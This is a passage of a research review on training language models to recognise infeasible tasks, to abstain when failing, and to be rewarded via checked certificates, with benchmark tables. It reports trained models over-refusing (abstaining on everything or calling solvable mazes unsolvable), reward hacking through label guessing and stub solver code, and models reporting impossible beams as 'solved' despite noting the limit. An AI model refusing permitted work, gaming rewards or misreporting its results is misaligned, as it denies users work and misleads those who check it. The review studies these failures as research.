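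The larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable problems. Between the 0% and 50% mixtures, it fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this drop may be due to less practice at solving rather than excessive refusal, because the unanswerable problems replaced answerable ones. About 13% of the rewritten problems were also faulty, so training on the 50% mixture may have rewarded wrong refusals on up to 6.5% of all problems.

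A model learns slowly from a realistic mixture because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers it already gives. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers to an infeasible instance are attempted solutions, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model reports infeasibility in 1% of its answers and GRPO samples eight at a time. About 8% of the groups then contain a report. If half of the instances are infeasible, about one group in 26 contains a correct report to reinforce, compared with one in 1,300 if 1% of the instances are infeasible.

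Balanced training makes sense at the start, even if infeasible instances will be rare later. The trainer can then lower their share towards the expected rate, or raise the penalty.

One-edit pairs are balanced automatically, and keeping both members in the same batch may help further. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses how a training step on one instance also shifts the model's verdict on others. In a batch of mostly feasible instances, these shifts favour "feasible" everywhere. If both members of a pair are present, the shifts from their shared features should roughly cancel, leaving mainly the effect of the detail that differs. Neither Bottman and Oblomkov nor Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing paired batches with shuffled ones.

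In the ScaleLogic experiments, a curriculum that starts with small instances and moves on to larger ones reduced the training needed for deep proofs. It also helps with infeasible instances, because a model can completely refute a small one but may earn the reward on a large one by guessing. Feasible and infeasible instances have to grow at the same pace, or size will predict the label. The penalty may also need to grow. As instances get harder, *s* and the threshold both fall, so a fixed penalty makes unjustified reports of infeasibility more attractive when the model is least able to solve the instances.

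### A balanced mixture in practice

Peng and colleagues used 637 training problems, 289 of them unsolvable. The problems included the game of 24, mazes, competition mathematics, Hamiltonian paths and cycles, and Hitori. A Hamiltonian path visits every point in a graph exactly once, and a Hamiltonian cycle does the same but returns to the start. In Hitori, the player shades cells in a grid of numbers until no unshaded number repeats in a row or column. Shaded cells must not share an edge, and the unshaded cells must stay connected.

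To make a solvable graph, the generator draws a round trip first and then adds random edges. To make an unsolvable one, it splits the graph in two, leaves dead ends or creates a bottleneck, and then adds only edges that preserve the flaw. The solver MiniSat then checks the label. For Hitori, the generator draws random grids and runs a constraint solver, keeping grids with exactly one solution as solvable and grids with none as unsolvable. All of these labels are sound, but a model may learn less from the graphs than expected, because a point with a single edge rules out a round trip and the model can find such a point by counting edges.

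The reward is 1 for a correct solution or a correct infeasibility report, 0 for a wrong solution and −0.5 for a false infeasibility report. The model can also answer that the problem is beyond its capabilities, which earns a positive reward if the model's current accuracy is below a target and a negative one if it is above. The target rises from 0.4 to 1 over 400 training steps. A fixed target of 0.4 gave an average score of 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the rising target, so the schedule seems to have mattered little.

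The table shows the percentages for Qwen3-4B before and after training.

| Task | Solvable, solved before | Solvable, solved after | Unsolvable, detected before | Unsolvable, detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 81.0 | 94.5 | 17.0 | 99.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 | 41.1 | 57.0 | 94.5 |
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 96.5 |
| Hitori | 34.5 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 94.5 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 | 96.5 | 55.6 | 98.9 |
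| Hard mazes | 13.3 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 89.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 67.9 | 69.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 |
| Average | 43.4 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 87.5 |

These are large gains from a few hundred problems. Mathematics improved least, perhaps because it had only 32 unsolvable training problems and each contradiction is different.

The table has no column for false infeasibility reports, and Peng and colleagues don't publish a rate for them, which makes some of the detection rates hard to interpret. Their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, detected 95.2% of the blocked easy mazes after training but solved none of the open ones. A model that called every maze unsolvable would detect all the blocked mazes and also solve none of the open ones. Qwen3-4B failed to solve 30.6% of the solvable problems. In the worst case, where it reported all of those as unsolvable, 74% of its infeasibility reports would be right if half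 the problems were unsolvable, but only 13% if one in twenty were.

The ablations separate the effect of the unsolvable data from the effect of the penalty. All the trained models in this table were trained for 120 steps. Each cell gives the percentage of solvable problems solved and the percentage of unsolvable problems detected.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 |
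| Solvable problems, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 |
| Solvable problems, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 |
| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 |

When every training problem is solvable, a report of infeasibility can only lose points under the penalty, and the smaller model almost stopped making such reports. Without the penalty, a false report scores no lower than a wrong solution, so training discourages it less. Detection even rose in both Qwen models. Rewarding the models for admitting they couldn't solve a problem may have also led them to report infeasibility more often, but the experiment doesn't test this.

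Once the training data included unsolvable problems, the penalty lowered the larger model's detection by 3.3 points and raised its accuracy on solvable problems by 2.0. The smaller model's detection fell by 10.8 points and its accuracy rose by 2.6. Peng and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile, and it could well be, depending on how many false reports the penalty prevented. In a shorter test, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 lowered detection from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised accuracy on solvable problems by less than a point.

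They also tested the trained models on two kinds of puzzle absent from the training data. On the 3-by-3 sliding-tile puzzle, the larger model detected only 15.8% of the unsolvable boards, and the smaller one 1.0%. Searching doesn't help much because a player can reach 181,440 positions from any start, far too many to write out. The practical proof uses parity, which none of the training puzzles required. Gemini 3 detected 97% of the unsolvable boards, so language models can do this task.

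On zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, the larger model detected 87% of the unsolvable ones, up from 69%. But it solved only 8.8% of the solvable ones, so the higher detection rate could again come from a habit of answering "unsolvable". The transfer results therefore give little reason to think that the models learned a general method of refutation.

### Learning to stop from one's own failures

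Some researchers train models to stop when they keep failing at a problem, whatever the reason for the failure. Because this training uses no infeasible instances, it needs no proofs of infeasibility, and the model can't learn artifacts of how such instances were generated.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a reward scheme called Reinforced Hesitation. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

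Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver works out who is who. With λ = 0, about 15% of the answers were wrong. With λ = 1, fewer than 2% were, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for part of training, before the rate fell back to 10%. With λ = 20, it eventually abstained on everything. On competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

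Arora and colleagues saw the same collapse with much milder rewards. In their maze, reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a safe square earned a smaller reward *g*, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. With *g* = 0.4, the usual algorithms took only a few training steps to produce a policy that always retreated. With *g* = 0.1, the policy stopped retreating. Only values around 0.2 preserved some of both behaviours, but progress soon stalled.

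This happens because ordinary policy gradients weight each outcome by its probability. If a policy retreats 99.9% of the time, successes are too rare to affect the next update much, even though each one gets a higher reward. The update away from retreating shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else.

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − *g*) log P(success) + *g* log P(no error)

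The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, so a rare success gets a large weight, which cancels the shrinking factor. The logarithmic objective also slightly changes the ideal behaviour. If an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, a model maximising the average reward should always attempt the problem when *p* is above *g*, and only then. Under the logarithmic objective, it should still attempt the problem a fraction (1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*) of the time when *p* is below *g*. With *g* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, that is 22%. For an infeasible instance, the first logarithm is minus infinity, but the algorithm drops that term when no sampled attempt succeeds, so training only discourages errors.

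On AIME mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced Qwen3-4B's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. One model learned five levels of caution, which the user selects with a sentence in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried something similar by stating the penalty in the prompt, but their model responded only weakly.

Rewards alone can also fail because the model never gives up. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, which is like the game of 24 but with other targets. Correct answers earned 1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1. The model still gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on 99% of the problems it failed to solve. The researchers then replaced the final answer in each failed attempt with an admission of failure and a short summary, and trained on these versions as well. The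 rate fell to 7%, and accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 59.7% before training.

### Giving up is not the same as reporting infeasibility

Giving up makes sense when the chance of success is low. In the notation above, that chance is (1 − *q*)*s*, which can be low because the instance is probably infeasible or because the model is unlikely to solve it even if it is feasible. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving an instance that is certainly feasible. A second instance is 95% likely to be infeasible, but the model would certainly solve it if it were feasible. The chance of success is 5% for both, so training only on the model's successes and failures gives it no incentive to treat them differently. But reporting that no solution exists would be wrong for the first instance and probably right for the second.

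A case study by Guan and colleagues shows how easily failing to find a solution gets confused with there being none. A trained model had to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. After many attempts, it refused and wrote that it had found no valid expression. Guan and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can assess solvability, yet they print a solution next to the model's response: (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68). It was reasonable for the model to give up, but it would have been wrong to answer "no solution exists".

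Mohamadi and colleagues provide another sign that abstention often reflects a temporary failure. When their λ = 1 model abstained on a Knights and Knaves puzzle, they repeatedly asked it the same question, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Asking again could not have helped if the puzzles had been infeasible.

Training only on solvable problems can even teach a model to discount contradictions. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, the model makes an algebra mistake in a problem about marbles and concludes that the product of two whole numbers is 5/3. It considers that there may be no solution, notes that the problem is stated to have several, and answers "I don't know". Doubting the contradiction was sensible here because it came from the model's own mistake. On an infeasible instance with the same wording, the same habit would make the model dismiss a valid proof that no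 solution exists.

Peng and colleagues' model could answer that a problem was unsolvable or that it was beyond the model's capabilities, and it seems to have used the two answers well on Hamiltonian cycles. Their published totals imply that it called about half of the solvable graphs beyond its capabilities and falsely reported at most about 11% of them as unsolvable, while detecting 94.5% of the unsolvable ones. Easily visible dead ends may have helped. Still, this is the best evidence here that one model can learn both to detect infeasibility and to recognize its own limits, and the model's training included infeasible instances. The two skills probably overlap, because both benefit from noticing that a search is making no progress, but reporting infeasibility also requires a reason why every other attempt would fail.

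### Paying only for a certificate

Training can require the model to show why an instance is infeasible by rewarding a report of infeasibility only if it includes a certificate that a program accepts, so that guessing the label alone earns no reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov show what can happen when infeasibility reports are rewarded without being checked. Their models read a Python function and either gave an input on which it fails or declared it correct, which amounts to reporting that no such input exists. Declaring a function correct always earned the same fixed reward. On a buggy function, a model could therefore take that reward or try a counterexample, which was valid about 70% of the time. If trying a counterexample earns less on average than the fixed reward, training can push the model towards calling nearly every function correct. This didn't happen in any run where trying a counterexample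 earned more on average.

Rewarding counterexamples much more heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct functions to be correct, although claiming a bug in one could never be rewarded. Learning to claim bugs in faulty functions had also made the models claim bugs in correct ones.

Their main experiment uses facts and rules, with one-edit pairs in which a goal either follows or doesn't, and both verdicts have certificates. For a goal that doesn't follow, the certificate is a list of everything that does, with a reason for each item. A program checks that the rules add nothing to the list and that the goal isn't on it. When only valid certificates earned a reward, the models correctly reported 90 to 99.5% of the infeasible instances throughout training. The share of valid certificates rose from 77% to 86% for proofs two levels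 deep and from 66% to 77% for proofs three levels deep.

The drop from 77% to 66% with one extra level points to the main drawback, which is that a model gains less from reporting when certificates are harder to write. If it can write a valid certificate with probability *p*, reporting earns *qpr* on average, so reporting is the better choice only when *q* exceeds *s*/(*pr* + *s*). With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 1, the threshold is 44% for a model that always succeeds, 89% for one that succeeds a tenth of the time and 98.8% for one that succeeds once in a hundred. If the proof is too long to write, reporting never earns a reward, and the model has the same incentives as if it were trained only on solvable instances.

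Raising *r* to compensate could cause the kind of spillover seen with the Python functions. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest raising it temporarily, so that the model practises writing certificates before the reward drops. They tested this on three-level proofs with a reward that also gave credit for unproved claims that the goal follows. When models trained on the final reward values from the start, the share of infeasible instances they reported correctly fell to between 4 and 15%, and it was still at most 47% after 160 training steps. When training began with the higher *r*, all three runs stayed at 67% or above.

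Rewards must depend on a real check of the certificate, because random rewards give the model no incentive to write better ones. In a comparison on two-level proofs, four runs rewarded valid certificates and four gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four runs with checks recovered from an early decline, while all four with random rewards collapsed.

For many problems, one extra search step multiplies the length of the certificate. In the game of 24, a model can prove infeasibility by listing every way to combine two of the numbers, then two of the remaining ones, and so on. There are up to 3,888 such sequences for four numbers and about 21 million for six. *TSLM* (2026) trained a model to write out this kind of branching search. The model recognised 97 of 100 unsolvable instances, while a model trained with GRPO recognised none. The approach works as long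 as the whole tree fits into the answer.

One way around this is to reward certificates where they are short and rely on labels elsewhere. *VeriLogic* (2026) does this for logical reasoning, rewarding a proof that a statement follows but scoring an unproved "does not follow" against the generator's label. Because those unproved answers are scored by label, the model can again earn reward through a shortcut.

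Another way is to let the model call a solver. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to translate a problem into formal logic, run Z3, repair mistakes and answer from the result, which may be that the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver handles the refutation, so a long proof adds little work for the model. But the translation has to be right, as with integer programs, and rewarding the answer "unsatisfiable" alone would also reward translations that add a contradiction by mistake.

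## Does the skill carry over to tasks in words and to agents?

People usually ask a model for a duty roster, a delivery or a repaired program rather than giving it a formula, so training on formal instances is much more useful if the model can also detect when such a request is impossible. One way to bring the training closer to these requests is to rewrite the formal instances in ordinary language while keeping their labels.

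### From clauses to a story

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turned 2,100 formulas into puzzles this way. GPT-4o first invents a setting and gives each variable a meaning in it, for example that a certain musician performs in a certain genre. It then rewrites the clauses one by one. A formula with four clauses can become:

- Carol performs in rock.
- Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice performs in jazz.
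- Alice does not perform in jazz.
- Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

The solver must decide whether all of these sentences can be true together. Carol performs in rock, so Bob must perform in jazz. Then Alice must perform in jazz too, which the third sentence rules out. The label stays correct after the rewriting if each sentence is true exactly when its clause is and the setting adds no rules of its own, because any refutation of the formula then also refutes the story.

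Both conditions can fail. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a clause means "if Dr. Brown is assigned project 0, then Dr. Brown is assigned project 1", but GPT-4o wrote "if Dr. Brown is *not* assigned project 0". If the other clauses put Dr. Brown on project 0 and keep him off project 1, the story has a solution even though the formula has none. The word "or" is another risk, because "Alice or Bob performs", "Alice performs" and "Bob performs" can all be true only if "or" allows both. Readers also bring their own knowledge, so a sensible reader would reject a solution that puts Anna in Paris and Rome at the same hour, even if the formula allows it. Wei and colleagues' prompt therefore states that the background imposes no extra constraints, but real requests don't include such a statement.

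Unintended extra rules can make only "satisfiable" labels wrong, because adding rules can't remove a contradiction. An "unsatisfiable" label can become wrong only if the rewriting changes a clause in the puzzle's unsatisfiable core, so a person can check it by reading just the sentences that express that core. To check a "satisfiable" label, a person need only confirm that the known solution makes every sentence true and breaks no unstated rule.

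Wei and colleagues checked the puzzles mostly by machine. GPT-4o compared each condition with its clause. A language model also translated the story back into a formula, and they discarded the puzzle if a solver gave this formula a different label from the original. This second check can miss errors because a model translates in both directions and may repeat a mistake or silently correct a garbled sentence. In a manual check of 100 examples, all the settings and 97% of the clause translations were right. The puzzles average about 21 clauses, so if the 97% counts single clauses, nearly half of the puzzles would contain a wrong one, though many such errors would leave the label unchanged.

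Fixed sentence templates avoid most of these errors but make the stories more uniform. For a stricter check, a solver can test whether the reconstructed formula agrees with the original on every assignment, instead of only comparing the two labels.

### How models did on the stories

The table shows the percentage of hard puzzles, those with 31 to 50 clauses, that several models labelled correctly.

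| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3 | 39.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracies on satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles add up to 100%, so it did no better than guessing "satisfiable" at random four times in five. Most of the models also favored "satisfiable", but DeepSeek-R1 favored "unsatisfiable". The models that favored "satisfiable" often gave that answer without a valid justification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly labelled 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles across all sizes, but gave a valid justification for only 46.1%, as judged by GPT-4o.

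These results are from 2025, and the benchmark is now close to solved. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0% on 525 of the puzzles, but they don't give separate scores for the two labels. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to translate the stories into code for a solver, which raised its score to 97.2%.

Their reward also discourages translations that add a contradiction by mistake. A correct answer earns one point, and a formula equivalent to the one behind the story earns another. Without the second point, accuracy was still 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas were equivalent to the originals. Some replies contained code that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned a small reward for working code.

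High scores on these stories may still partly reflect how the puzzles were generated. The puzzles average 21 clauses over 36 variables, and random formulas with so few clauses per variable, each containing two or three literals, usually have a solution. The unsatisfiable puzzles therefore probably contain small contradictions that a model could learn to spot.

### Planning agents that hardly ever report an impossible task

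A model solving a puzzle of this kind is asked whether the conditions fit together, but an agent is given a goal and has to notice by itself that no sequence of actions reaches it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested this with 50 planning tasks, ten of them unsolvable. Each task has a hidden version in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks to programs, and an English description that GPT-5 wrote from it and the researchers checked by hand. A program checks every action against the hidden version, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the English.

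The four models either wrote a complete plan or acted step by step, using some tools to inspect the situation and others to change it. An action that broke the rules ended the attempt. Of the 32 correct reports of infeasibility mentioned at the start (8.9% of 360 attempts), 22 came from the 240 attempts at a complete plan and 10 from the 120 step-by-step attempts. The models rarely reported infeasibility, but they were almost always right when they did, with only one false report in 1,440 attempts on solvable tasks.

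The 8.9% is based on only ten different tasks, and 13 of the 22 reports in the complete-plan setting are about just one of them. In that task, a robot has to move balls, but at the start neither of its grippers is free or holding a ball, so it can never pick anything up. This obstacle can be seen from the starting state alone, which may be why the models noticed it more often.

When prompted to reason first, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones. When the agents acted step by step and failed to recognise an unsolvable task, they ended by taking a forbidden action about nine times in ten. Across all tasks, they inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, so they often had little chance to discover the obstacle.

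The prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable, so the lack of that option can't explain the low rate. However, these were older models that had not been trained for long reasoning.

### Impossible beams reported as solved

Newer models can recognise that a request is impossible and still comply. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed this with engineering problems about steel beams and spinning turbine disks. The paper's generator picks a design and calculates the load at which the beam collapses or the speed at which the disk bursts. It then states a load or speed a chosen percentage above or below that limit.

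For the beams, one method finds a way the beam could collapse, which gives an upper bound on its load limit. Another finds internal forces the beam can bear, which gives a lower bound. The two bounds agree to about 15 digits, so the labels are very reliable within the stated mechanical model. The stated load or speed alone hardly predicts the label, whereas in Yang and Wang's earlier problems it was almost enough to determine it.

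One of the beams collapses at 1.701 times its nominal load, but the problem describes loading it to 2.211 times, which is 30% above the collapse load. The model has to calculate four quantities and give the whole reply the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three of the quantities don't depend on this load. The fourth, the bending moment that remains after unloading, has no valid value because the beam can't carry the load.

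Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received and no possible ones, even though the ordinary prompt doesn't mention that a problem may be impossible. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams, although they solved at least 19 of 20 possible ones. When asked separately for the limits, these three models typically erred by at most 0.014%, so poor calculation doesn't explain why they accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond collapse.

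Yang and Wang then asked the model about new designs in two ways. In one prompt, they requested the full answer and told the model to decline if any quantity had no valid value. In the other, they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed.

| Model and designs | Impossible designs | Accepted in full answers | Of these, rejected when asked only about feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
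| Opus 5, beams and disks | 40 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | 20 | 6 | 6 |

When asked only whether a design was feasible, both models rejected all of the impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Opus 5 accepted an impossible design in 21 full answers. In 10 of these, it stated that the load or speed was beyond the limit, then gave the status "solved". In five more, it gave a limit below the stated value but did not conclude that the value was too high.

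It is unclear why. The models may keep the status "solved" to avoid discarding valid answers, but one result counts against this explanation. Opus 5 rejected more beams when the problem asked for more quantities with valid answers (18 of 20 with three such quantities, 14 of 20 with none). Giving each quantity its own status raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 14 of 20 on the original beams but did not consistently help on new designs.

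Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt also had mixed effects. The scoring was one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for declining. Under it, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from five without the penalty, and rejected no possible ones. Haiku 5.5, however, declined 16 of 20 possible beams.

The beams also show that a label that depends on exact numbers can be wrong when the task is put into words. If a reader treats the printed numbers as rounded, every beam in the main set that is labeled impossible but exceeds its limit by 3% or less could be possible. The new designs avoid this by stating that the numbers are exact.

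### Asking for a solution without a warning

Recognising infeasibility when asked and pointing it out unprompted are separate behaviours. Much of the formal data covers only the first. The *SATBench* prompt, for example, asks for one of two labels and explains what to do if the puzzle is unsatisfiable. A model trained on such prompts may become very good at answering that question but still fail to mention infeasibility when a user asks for an impossible schedule.

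To train the second behaviour, the prompt should ask for a solution without warning that there may be none. The wording must be the same for feasible and infeasible instances, since a warning that appears mostly with infeasible ones would be an artifact. The required output should also vary, because Opus 5's behaviour depended heavily on the form of the question.

Leaving out the warning makes early training harder, because the model produces fewer correct reports to reinforce. A trainer could start with warnings and remove them from a growing share of the prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this. Some direct questions about feasibility should probably stay in the training data, because users ask those too.

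The reward can also discourage replies that contradict themselves. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes Judge-Then-Solve, a method in which the model first judges whether a question contains enough information and then answers or abstains. Part of the reward depends on whether the model follows its own judgment. The method targets missing information, but the same rule could penalise a model for calculating a collapse and then reporting "solved".

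### Realistic requests without a proof

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, started instead from realistic requests to agents with tools. They made four unsolvable versions of each of 100 solvable tasks, 400 in total. For three of the versions, language models rewrote the request to add contradictory constraints, to depend on private information that the agent can't get, or to require a tool that had been removed. For the fourth, a program deleted the images that the task needs. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, for some of the 12 tested models.

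| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Removed tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 61 | 10 | 2 | 44 |

All 12 models refused between 60 and 80% of the contradictory requests, but their refusal rates on the other kinds varied widely. Sun and colleagues conclude that models notice a stated contradiction more easily than something absent. This matters for choosing formal training data, because a planted core consists entirely of clauses in the text and so resembles the requests that models already handle best. Planning tasks with a missing truck or a broken gripper are closer to the other kinds of request.

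The labels are less certain than those of formal instances. Sun and colleagues compare their tasks to a formal planning task that requires making tea without a cup. In the formal task, the list of objects is complete and the actions are fixed, so a program can prove that no plan exists. In an ordinary kitchen, someone could use a bowl. The benchmark has no complete list of what can happen, and its instructions for creating contradictions aim to rule out the *standard* methods, so an unusual one may still work. Missing information is a different case because the agent could ask the user for it.

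Human review can make such labels fairly reliable. The generator in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* removes tools that all successful runs had used, and reviewers found over 94% of its infeasible labels correct. That is accurate enough for many tests, but in training, the wrong labels would reward an agent for giving up on tasks it could have completed.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' design is a compromise that pairs an everyday request with an underlying formal task. The requests must be about worlds that someone has fully described, but a generator can then prove that each label is correct and check every action.

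### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained a model on instances proved infeasible and then measured whether it reports when a tool-use or coding task is impossible. Peng and colleagues tested transfer only to other puzzles. Sun and Meel trained on the *SATBench* stories and tested on 1,901 other puzzles, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. But those puzzles all have solutions, so the test didn't measure whether the model got better at recognizing infeasibility. Sun and Meel leave more general coding and agents with richer tools to future work.

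The skill may transfer only partially. Even within one type of problem, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model missed many more infeasible instances when the distribution changed. Formal instances also include all the relevant information, while an agent learns about its surroundings by acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of paired tasks in which an agent should either act or hold back, points out that the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has used a tool. By then, the agent may already have done something irreversible. Training on formal instances could even lead an agent to report feasible tasks as infeasible. In a formula or a planning task, anything that isn't listed doesn't exist. An agent that carried this assumption over might declare a task impossible because a program is missing, when it could install the program.

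A direct test would be to train three copies of the same model: the first on solvable tasks only, the second also on proved infeasible instances with a question about feasibility, and the third on the same mix but with only a request for a solution. All three would then be tested on paired agent tasks, with and without a warning that some are impossible. If the third copy reported more impossible tasks than the second when there was no warning, and made no more false reports on the solvable ones, that would be good evidence for leaving the feasibility question out of the training prompts.
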